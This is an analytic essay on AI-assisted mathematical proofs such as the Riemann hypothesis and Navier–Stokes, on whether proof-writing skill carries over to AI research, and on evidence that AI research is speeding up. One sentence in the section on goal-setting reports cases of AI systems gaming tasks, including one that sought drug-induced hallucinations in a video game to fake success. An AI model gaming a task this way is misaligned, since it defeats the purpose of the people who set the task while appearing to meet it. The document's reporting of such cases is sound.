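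News reports disagree about who deserves credit for this step. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the whole step. In the letter, Alpöge writes that the toy problem "led us to examine chaining theta lifts" and credits Claude by name only with the length. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the standard estimate of this count is wrong by no more than roughly √*X*, so √*X* was perhaps a natural guess for the length, and Alpöge asks what else it could have been. On its own, his one detailed example is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than his statement that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. But he says there were tens of such moments, and Claude may have worked more independently in the others.

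Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or his computing budget, which would settle much of this. In a footnote he admits that he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out. His account of them relies on a machine-written summary and, he warns, "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz of Cornell University called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. He also told the New York Times that Alpöge clearly played the central role in guiding which concepts Claude explored, according to UDN's *AI挑戰160年數學難題 研究員稱找到黎曼猜想證明*. That sounds right, but Strogatz spoke just after the proof appeared, so he was probably relying on the same letter.

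Anthropic's August run gives a rough idea of what Claude could do without Alpöge's direction. Claude had the same target and little help beyond encouragement, and it failed. Anthropic didn't expect the August techniques to lead to a proof, and James Maynard saw no way they could. Something else must have made the difference by November. Alpöge's guidance is an obvious candidate, but he also used an internal version of Claude that may have been stronger than the August one, could build on OpenAI's October results, and may have had more computing power.

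### Checking a proof that nobody had read

The proof that Alpöge released consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, only one of which contained any comments. HeadTopics describes how Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it:

1. He compiled all the files without errors.
2. He confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's library, mathlib, defines it.
3. He checked that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so that nobody had slipped in the hypothesis itself as an assumption.
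4. He ran independent checkers, including nanoda, which accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche, which took just over three.

Independent checkers matter because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have rewritten Lean's core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Mint adds that the checker con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. The Lean and mathlib groups also ran their checks on an inert copy of the files, in case the originals contained malicious code.

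None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. Comparing the statements was also easy, because mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis. When AI solves a famous problem in Lean, people have almost nothing left to judge, because programs check whether the proof is right and people already agreed that it would be worth having.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers tried to shrink it by deleting unused code, but this removed at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of which mathlib didn't have.

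On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Sernau says he expanded all the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, while people gave direction and advice, so the division of labour was similar to the one Alpöge describes.

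Michael Rubinstein has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea as constructing objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict, much as a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000. Rubinstein's longer account, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Other people have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also with extensive AI help, but no independent mathematician has reviewed the whole argument.

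### A greater result can be weaker evidence

| What someone had to supply | Single-prompt results | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Mostly people | People | Alpöge |
| The line of attack | AI | AI, if OpenAI's account is right | Alpöge at first, then both |
| Corrections on the way | AI | Apparently AI | Unclear without the prompts; probably both |
| Judging that it is right | Experts, or Lean where a formal proof exists | Lean and experts | Lean, after people compared the statements |
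| Judging that it is worth having | People | People, in advance | People, in advance |

In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating calls the step from OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to the full hypothesis a "very big leap forward". If OpenAI's model proved the weaker statement from a single prompt, as it did most of its October results, that proof is better evidence of autonomy than the proof of the full hypothesis.

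A small human contribution can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a proof. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas and a model has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Working alone, the model finds all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a human partner can supply any one missing idea, the pair succeeds whenever the model misses at most one, which happens about 74% of the time, more than double the model's success rate alone.

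So it could be true both that Claude did most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis and that it would have failed without Alpöge. A company that wants theorems should be happy with such a partnership, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI can do research unsupervised, because Alpöge is an exceptional number theorist and few problems have a collaborator that good.

Epoch AI had difficulty recording who had solved the problems in its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. Until September, it marked a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise as solved by humans. One of the problems asks for a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M23. A team solved it in August with the help of AI, and one member said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another said that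 people had clearly made some of the most important decisions. Epoch therefore marked the problem as solved by humans.

By 16 September, Epoch had seen people solve several problems by actively directing AI over many rounds. Probably nobody would have solved these problems without AI. Because calling the solutions either "human" or "AI" would hide part of how they were produced, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and applied it to several earlier results. For analyses that allow only two categories, it suggests counting these cases as AI solutions. That makes sense for measuring whether AI made the difference, but the older, stricter rule is better for measuring autonomy.

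### Can AI choose the problems?

In almost every case so far, people chose the problem. AI systems can produce questions, but it is harder to show that they can produce good ones. Coming up with good questions is a large part of research taste.

Claude's August by-product is only modest evidence that AI systems have research taste, because a stronger partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is almost bound to interest someone. Seeing what should follow the Riemann proof didn't take much taste either. Alpöge's letter had already named the next target, the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a further family of functions. On 29 November the organization Axiom Math announced an extension to some of those functions, though its formal proof still assumes three outside results without proving them.

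Mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself because those questions were so odd. If it did, they are poor evidence of its taste. A question that goes against expert opinion can still be good, though, as the unit distance disproof showed.

A more ambitious claim has circulated about Bel, an internal OpenAI model. On 23 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) used the social network Mastodon to post a passage from an essay. The essay's author wrote that AI companies were trying to establish that their newest systems had early signs of research taste in mathematics. The author also wrote that OpenAI was going to say Bel could start from a single problem in a mathematician's research area, then find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme without help. This is a second-hand prediction of what a company would claim, so it's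 very weak evidence about what Bel can do.

If the claim is true, though, Bel would be doing more than any system that works through a list, because it would find its own questions. But a mathematician would still have founded the programme, and somebody would have picked the starting problem. Mathematicians also need taste to decide which problems matter, because they can't work on everything. Bel would be fast enough to solve every related problem, so it wouldn't have to choose. In a field where each attempt takes few resources, that might be nearly as good as having taste.

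Mathematicians also choose problems for what they expect to learn from them. Maynard told the New York Times that basically nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and that people really want to know why it is true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that Alpöge's proof doesn't answer that question at all. Better explanations may fix this, but training a system to finish proofs does little to make it choose questions whose answers would explain something.

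Solving problems that other people have posed, as in First Proof, can't measure this kind of judgment. Asking a model to rank well-known open problems by importance can't measure it either, because the model can learn their reputations from the literature. A better test would collect new questions from AI systems and from mathematicians in the same field, hide who wrote them, and have specialists rank them before anyone tries to solve them. The specialists could be wrong, so the organizers would also have to wait several years to see which questions led to further work.

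## Does skill at proofs carry over to AI research?

AI models have become better at proving theorems and at some kinds of AI research over the same period, but this doesn't show that the first skill produced the second. Developers can train the same model on both mathematics and programming by trial and error, using programs to grade its work. If practice at proofs makes a model a better AI researcher, it should also improve at the parts of AI research that programs can't grade. If the two skills come from the same kind of training instead, progress should be fast where programs can grade the work and slower elsewhere. A direct test would be to train a model further on proofs alone and measure its skill at AI research before and after. The evidence so far is less direct, and most of it fits the second explanation better.

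### How the two kinds of work differ

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper that the question came from, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The proof checker Lean would reject a proof about all possible signals that covered only a few of them. Experimental papers have no such checker, so readers have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

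A proof checker also gives the same result every time, whereas most measurements in AI research are noisy. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a researcher wants to know whether a change has raised its true accuracy to 71%. Chance typically moves each score by about √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores by about 2 points. The researcher would need nearly 17,000 questions for a one-point gain to be twice the typical error in that difference. Training adds more noise, because the same method can produce a better or worse model depending on the random numbers it starts from.

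An attempt at a proof mostly uses computing power for thinking, and the cost varies enormously. OpenAI's ten August results needed tokens worth roughly $2,000, while Aaronson estimates that the computing power behind the Navier–Stokes solution cost at least about $15 million. AI research also requires paying for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 to spend on the language model, plus credits for graphics processors to run its experiments. OpenAI gave its October model about 4,000 problems. The same number of research questions at $3,000 each would cost up to $12 million, not counting experiments, and experts would need days to grade each paper.

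Feedback also takes longer in AI research. One independent checker went through the whole Riemann proof in about three minutes. The second agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was studying the personas that language models adopt. It committed its last day to a new method, and needed nine hours on three graphics processors to learn that the method had failed. A leading company's largest training runs can take months, and the company may learn only near the end whether an early decision was right.

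The last difference is who sets the goal. Even Kirgis and colleagues' agents got their questions from the original authors, but a company that wants to automate its research needs a person or a system to choose them. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions. A company may also measure progress with a number that can improve without bringing it closer to its goal. Dharna and colleagues collected cases of AI systems that met a task's literal requirements but not its purpose, including one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. A correctly stated theorem avoids this problem, because any proof that Lean accepts proves what people wanted to know.

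### A win that disappears at scale

Researchers usually try a new training method on small models first, because they have enough computing power for many small runs. Suppose a model's error falls as computing power *C* grows, and equals *C*^(−0.10) with the usual method and 0.9 × *C*^(−0.09) with a new one. Here *C* = 1 is the computing power used in the smallest experiment. These numbers are invented, but the errors of language models often follow curves of roughly this shape.

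| Computing power | Error, usual method | Error, new method | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 10% less error |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.483 | 4% less error |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.260 | 3% more error |

The curves cross at about 38,000 times the computing power of the smallest experiment. A researcher who tested the new method up to 1,000 times that amount would see it win every time, but would be wrong to use it for the largest model. The shrinking margin is a warning, but measurement noise could easily hide it. Mathematics has no equivalent problem. Once Lean has accepted a theorem about every whole number *n*, the theorem holds for *n* = 10 and for *n* = 10^100 without further testing.

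In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt points out, for example, that some ways of speeding up a full-scale training run, such as letting the machines work with less coordination, also change the resulting model. Measuring how much worse the model has become takes expensive experiments. When a speedup is supposed to leave a program's output unchanged, a cheap test can compare the old output with the new.

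### AI research with a number to improve

In AI research, AI systems have made their clearest gains on tasks with a numerical score to improve. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs toward a higher score, had found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. It had also sped up an important piece of the code for training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total fell by only 1% because this code was a small part of training. If it ran 1.23 times as fast, it needed about 19% less time, so it must originally have accounted for about 5% of the training time.

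Anthropic uses a similar task to test its own models. Each model gets a program that trains a small AI model, and Anthropic measures how much faster it can make the program run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That is very fast progress on a fixed task, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its main models 52 times as fast. The test program presumably had a lot of waste, while a company's engineers have already removed most of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run.

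Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on something closer to a scientific question: how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Several agents searched for better methods in parallel, and a program scored each method by how well the strong model performed afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues, who surveyed such experiments, note that these agents did better than human researchers in a limited comparison. Their survey also lists agents that beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping with the later training of a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page report that came with the models.

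Greenblatt's experiments are about software in general. In early 2026 he gave AI agents two projects that he thought would each take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and occasionally had to remind the agents to keep going or clean up their code. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. In one, their program came close to or even beat a large commercial one in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was low.

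Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. A bad decision does little damage because a test exposes it and the agent tries something else. He estimated that with this method, and a budget similar to a person's pay, publicly available models could complete about half of the software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and take a person somewhere between a month and several years. The tasks they could complete were about 20 times as long as the research organization METR had measured on its own set of tasks, while he had expected them to be about four times as long.

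Easy checking helps both when the company trains the model and when the model works on the task. Greenblatt says he previously underestimated this. He now expects agents to do much worse on tasks that only the developer can grade in training than on tasks they can check as they work, with a much smaller further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Lean proofs are among the easiest tasks, since an agent can run the checker repeatedly as it works. But OpenAI's model had no checker to use while working on the unit distance problem. Its disproof is therefore a more encouraging precedent for AI research with slow or expensive tests than any proof an agent found by repeatedly checking its attempts in Lean.

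Greenblatt thinks only a small part of current AI research is both easy to check and requires few new ideas. The best examples of such work are well-specified internal tools, faster versions of experiments that someone has already described precisely, and tests of different prompts against a cheap benchmark. When he asked his agents to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimized heavily, they achieved about as much as a strong professional would in a few days, or perhaps a little over a week. They mostly made small adjustments, because they were poor at coming up with ideas and at deciding which ones were worth pursuing.

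He also gives a reason to expect more from such agents than this suggests. As he understands it, much of the progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, so engineers with mediocre taste who worked extremely fast would still speed it up a lot. People would have to supply ideas and some of the judgment, but the agents could do months of work between decisions.

### AI research without one

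Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, with full use of a computer and the internet, to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They worked on questions that other researchers had spent months on, and they couldn't look up the answers because those researchers' papers were not online. The same researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission.

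Both authors rejected the agents' work. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. They did find some minor results interesting, and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents also did all the engineering. They debugged crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed people only for logistics, such as a bug in the software that ran them, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators to predict this beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

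The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method five hours in, after one quick positive result. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them when the results were disappointing. Neither spent half of its language model budget, although both were encouraged to use it.

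Both agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they needed a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts for training, much as they use Lean's verdicts on proofs. That would remove one of the main differences between proofs and AI research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would recognize good research or reject everything.

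Two rejections are a very small sample. OpenAI's October model produced full or partial solutions to 9.3% of its problems, and an agent with that success rate on research questions would fail two out of two 82% of the time (0.907²). The rejections therefore don't show that AI is worse at AI research than at famous open problems. *First Proof* is a fairer comparison because people had already answered its questions too. At least one of four AI systems passed on seven of the ten questions in its second batch, and an agent with a 70% chance of success on each question would fail twice in a row only 9% of the time. This suggests a real difference between the two kinds of work, although the 70% counts a question as passed if any of the four systems passed it.

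The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the agent's. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably don't come from a weakness specific to Opus 4.8 or its software. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so some of these failures may already be less common.

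In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Several OpenAI teams have seen attendance fall at sessions they held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one has stopped holding them. But over the six months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

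An intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed help, since researchers sometimes change their minds about what they want. But OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining tasks were probably easier to check than average, and people may have intervened more often in the tasks it left out. By comparison, OpenAI says that most of its October proofs came from a single prompt. The model that produced them was probably stronger than the agents OpenAI's researchers had been using earlier in the year, but people also have much less to explain along the way when a problem is well posed.

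### Can models tell which research will pay off?

Few people have tried to measure research taste in AI research directly. TastyBench, a small benchmark, tests whether a language model can predict which papers will be influential. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked these by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. A language model then saw summaries of two papers at a time and chose the more promising one, and TastyBench combined the model's choices into a second ranking.

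Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the real ranking, and longer summaries didn't help much. The papers were more than a year old when these models came out, so their training data may even have mentioned some of the successes. But citations also depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper, and nobody gave the same task to human researchers, who might do just as badly. So the test is only evidence against superhuman taste in models from late 2025.

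Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of taste, the choice of what to do next in an investigation. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it picked a moment when the researcher had chosen a direction and compared that choice with the next step that various models proposed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 55% and Opus 4.7 scored 59%. The steady rise is some evidence that taste can be improved. But the researchers had already chosen the problem, and deciding what to try next when a training run keeps crashing is easier than deciding which of ten healthy projects should get more computing power.

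Greenblatt's impression, which fits both tests, is that AI models often have bad taste and judgment, that these improve much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks, and that taste learned in one field doesn't carry over well to another. If he is right about the last point, a model could develop excellent instincts for number theory and gain little from them in AI research. He partly got around the problem in his own safety research by having agents do a project far more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work. This let them do fairly straightforward research that might take a person between a day and a few weeks. The method would not work for experiments that each need a large share of a company's computing power, because the company couldn't run them all.

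### Which tasks in AI research resemble a proof?

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. (O*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations.) Epoch rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. It doesn't rate how easy each task is to check, so the last column of this table is a rough judgment based on the differences described above.

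| Category | What it covers | Example | Resemblance to proving a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue and fund | Whether to scale up a training recipe | None; the decision sets the goal |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Finding an experiment that separates two explanations | Slight; it takes ideas, but no program can grade them |
| Build | Code and datasets | Making a program faster with the same output | Close, if good tests exist |
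| Run | Training runs, hardware, serving users | Noticing that a run has gone wrong and restoring it | Partial; a crash is obvious, a slow decline isn't |
| Analyze | Experiments and models | Deciding whether a gain is real | Slight; a program can check the arithmetic but not the interpretation |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Writing a memo on the main results | Very little |

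In Epoch's scheme, a rating of 3 means that AI does large parts of a task under close direction, a 4 means that it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it, and a 5 means that it needs little or no help. OpenAI's October model would deserve a 5 for finding a proof once someone has stated the problem. The interventions OpenAI recorded in its own research suggest about a 3 or a 4 for well-defined tasks that take a person several hours.

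OpenAI has sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch's categories. All kinds of research activity grew between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained a minimal share. That fits the table, but share of output is a poor measure of importance, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project may take thousands of lines.

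AI could also speed up research without ever becoming good at the tasks in the first two rows. Epoch warns that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble current human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss. In an extreme thought experiment, Greenblatt supposes that AI could do easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people, but was no better than today at anything else. He thinks AI research would still accelerate massively, for example through enormous numbers of small experiments. No one knows how much smaller the advantage could be before this stopped being true. The training-methods example in the table shows one limit, since no number of small experiments can fully replace a test at the scale where the method will be used.

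### Do the solved problems make AI faster?

Some of the open-problem results concern computation itself, so they might speed up AI research even if no skill carries over. The most promising candidate is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running a language model. The usual method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices uses *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the answer, or *n*³ in total. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A method for small matrices also works for large ones, because one can divide a large matrix into blocks and treat the blocks as entries (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

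Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be halved in size ten times, so multiplying two of them takes 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, multiplications by the usual method and 7^10, or about 282 million, by Strassen's, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. In general, Strassen's method needs about *n*^2.807 multiplications for matrices with *n* rows and columns. An OpenAI manuscript dated 2 October claimed to lower the exponent to 2.25, from the previous record of about 2.371, and the manuscript of 24 November claims that nobody can do better.

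A smaller exponent guarantees fewer operations only when *n* is large enough. Suppose a new method takes *K* × *n*^(9/4) operations, where *K* is a constant, and the usual one takes *n*³. The new method takes fewer operations only when *n* exceeds *K*^(4/3). If *K* is 100, that threshold is about 500 rows. If *K* is a million, it is 100 million rows, and a single matrix of that size would have 10^16 entries and fill 20,000 terabytes at two bytes per entry. The invented training method had the opposite problem, since its advantage at small scale became a disadvantage at large scale.

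The record-setting methods of recent decades have had enormous constants, and the October method may too. thezvi quotes a remark that nobody had yet found a case where it is faster in practice. Counting multiplications also leaves out much of what determines a real program's speed. Strassen's original method uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, but it needs 18 block additions instead of four, and the processor has to move the blocks in and out of memory. NVIDIA's instructions for programmers use the usual method, which suits its hardware very well. They divide the answer into tiles that the chip computes separately, and special circuits called Tensor Cores multiply small blocks extremely quickly. A method with fewer multiplications has to be faster than the usual method running on these circuits.

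The November result contains no new method, so it can't directly speed anything up. The claim is that any circuit for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. For matrices with 1,024 rows, that is about 3 million, several hundred times fewer than the usual method uses, so the claimed limit doesn't rule out large improvements to current programs. The result would mainly help researchers avoid searching for an exponent below 9/4.

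*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* outlines OpenAI's argument, a proof by contradiction that uses a different task, checking whether any of several lists contains a repeated item. A faster way of multiplying matrices would allow the circuits for this task to be compressed below a size that mathematicians already know is necessary. The Lean version covers only circuits without division, but this restriction may matter little, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from many computations of this kind without adding much computation. An expert still needs to check that the formal statement matches the paper, as the Navier–Stokes result showed. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research output that may contain problems.

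NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* suggests that the result could guide later work on algorithms and AI. That is possible but would take time. So far, AlphaEvolve's improvement to one piece of Gemini's training code has sped up AI development more than results on the exponent of matrix multiplication have. The improvement cut training time by only 1%, but engineers could measure the gain on their own machines and start using it.

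## Has AI research itself sped up?

If the ability behind the open-problem results were already automating AI research, AI would be improving faster than before. Researchers have looked for this acceleration in public records of discoveries, benchmark scores and Anthropic's internal data. The public records show little sign of it in the kind of work that most resembles AI research. Anthropic's data suggest that its models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, although people still lead most of the work.

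### The public record of discoveries

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR (14 August 2026), covers security flaws in software, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms. They gathered every historical series they could find and checked whether each one's slope changed around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, including those not credited to AI, since AI can also speed up people who don't mention it. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

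| Series | Earlier pace | 2026, up to the date given |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported in cURL (data transfer) | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Flaws reported in OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Flaws reported by Microsoft | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Ben Green's list of 100 open problems | Just under 2 solved a year | 2 solved, and half of another, by August |
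| Playing strength of Stockfish (chess) | About 50 rating points a year | No change in pace |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Fell by 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024 | No change |

The discovery of security flaws has accelerated most sharply, but the counts exaggerate the acceleration. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while those that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10%. Exploitation often comes months after a report, so the gap may still close.

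In August, Cunningham and Rush thought that mathematics had probably accelerated too. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. The Erdős problems gave a larger sample, but the only dates available were the years of the papers cited on Bloom's website. The site also carries a warning against using it to measure how fast people solve the problems. Solutions had also become more frequent in 2024, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

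Of the three, the algorithms are the closest to AI research, and none of the seven series showed a clear change in slope. One series tracks a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. In a similar competition for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not outstanding by historical standards. The developers of the chess program Stockfish have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

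Cunningham and Rush call this somewhat of a puzzle. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. The note offers four possible explanations:

- People may have spent much more on AI in some fields. Anthropic, for example, pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws.
- AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, compared with people.
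- Companies may keep some discoveries secret.
- Poor data may hide an acceleration in some fields.

Secrecy would distort the record of algorithms more than the record of mathematics, because companies gain by announcing proofs of famous theorems but also by hiding faster ways to train their models. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier models, which may hold back everyone outside the company. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the chess program Stockfish, though, since anyone can contribute to it. Perhaps few people have thought a chess program worth paying for a large AI search.

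The results from September to November make it hard to doubt that mathematics has sped up. In the quarter-century after the Clay Institute chose its seven problems, mathematicians solved one. At that rate, the chance of a solution in any given year is about 4%, and the chance of two is below 0.1%. The Riemann hypothesis has now been solved, and perhaps the Navier–Stokes problem has too. A rate based on a single event is very rough, but OpenAI's October release is further evidence of a speedup.

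One of the seven series on algorithms may also have changed. If OpenAI's October manuscript is right, it lowers the exponent of matrix multiplication roughly 50 times as much as all the improvements from 2010 to 2024 combined. But a smaller exponent doesn't necessarily make real programs faster, so this is another mathematical result. The autumn's proofs are no evidence of faster progress in the other six series, which measure programs that people run.

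### Benchmark scores

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. Epoch fitted straight and upward-bending curves to each measure's history and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which people developed, so this is not evidence that AI had begun to automate research.

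Epoch also combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Epoch dates the faster trend in this index to early 2024. In spring 2026, he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the acceleration is clear only when you include unreleased models.

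### Anthropic's internal figures

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the increase happened within five months. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a person still supervises the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. These percentages measure how the company divides its work, not how quickly it finishes, so they don't show whether research has sped up.

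Anthropic's safety decisions depend partly on a separate test for pace. Cotra (2026) explains the test's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more that month, and later at 1.7 times.

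METR examined Anthropic's records and unreleased models and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the findings, which METR published on 5 November. Progress on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (0.8 × 90% = 72% faster).

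This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organizations are unsure how to interpret much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

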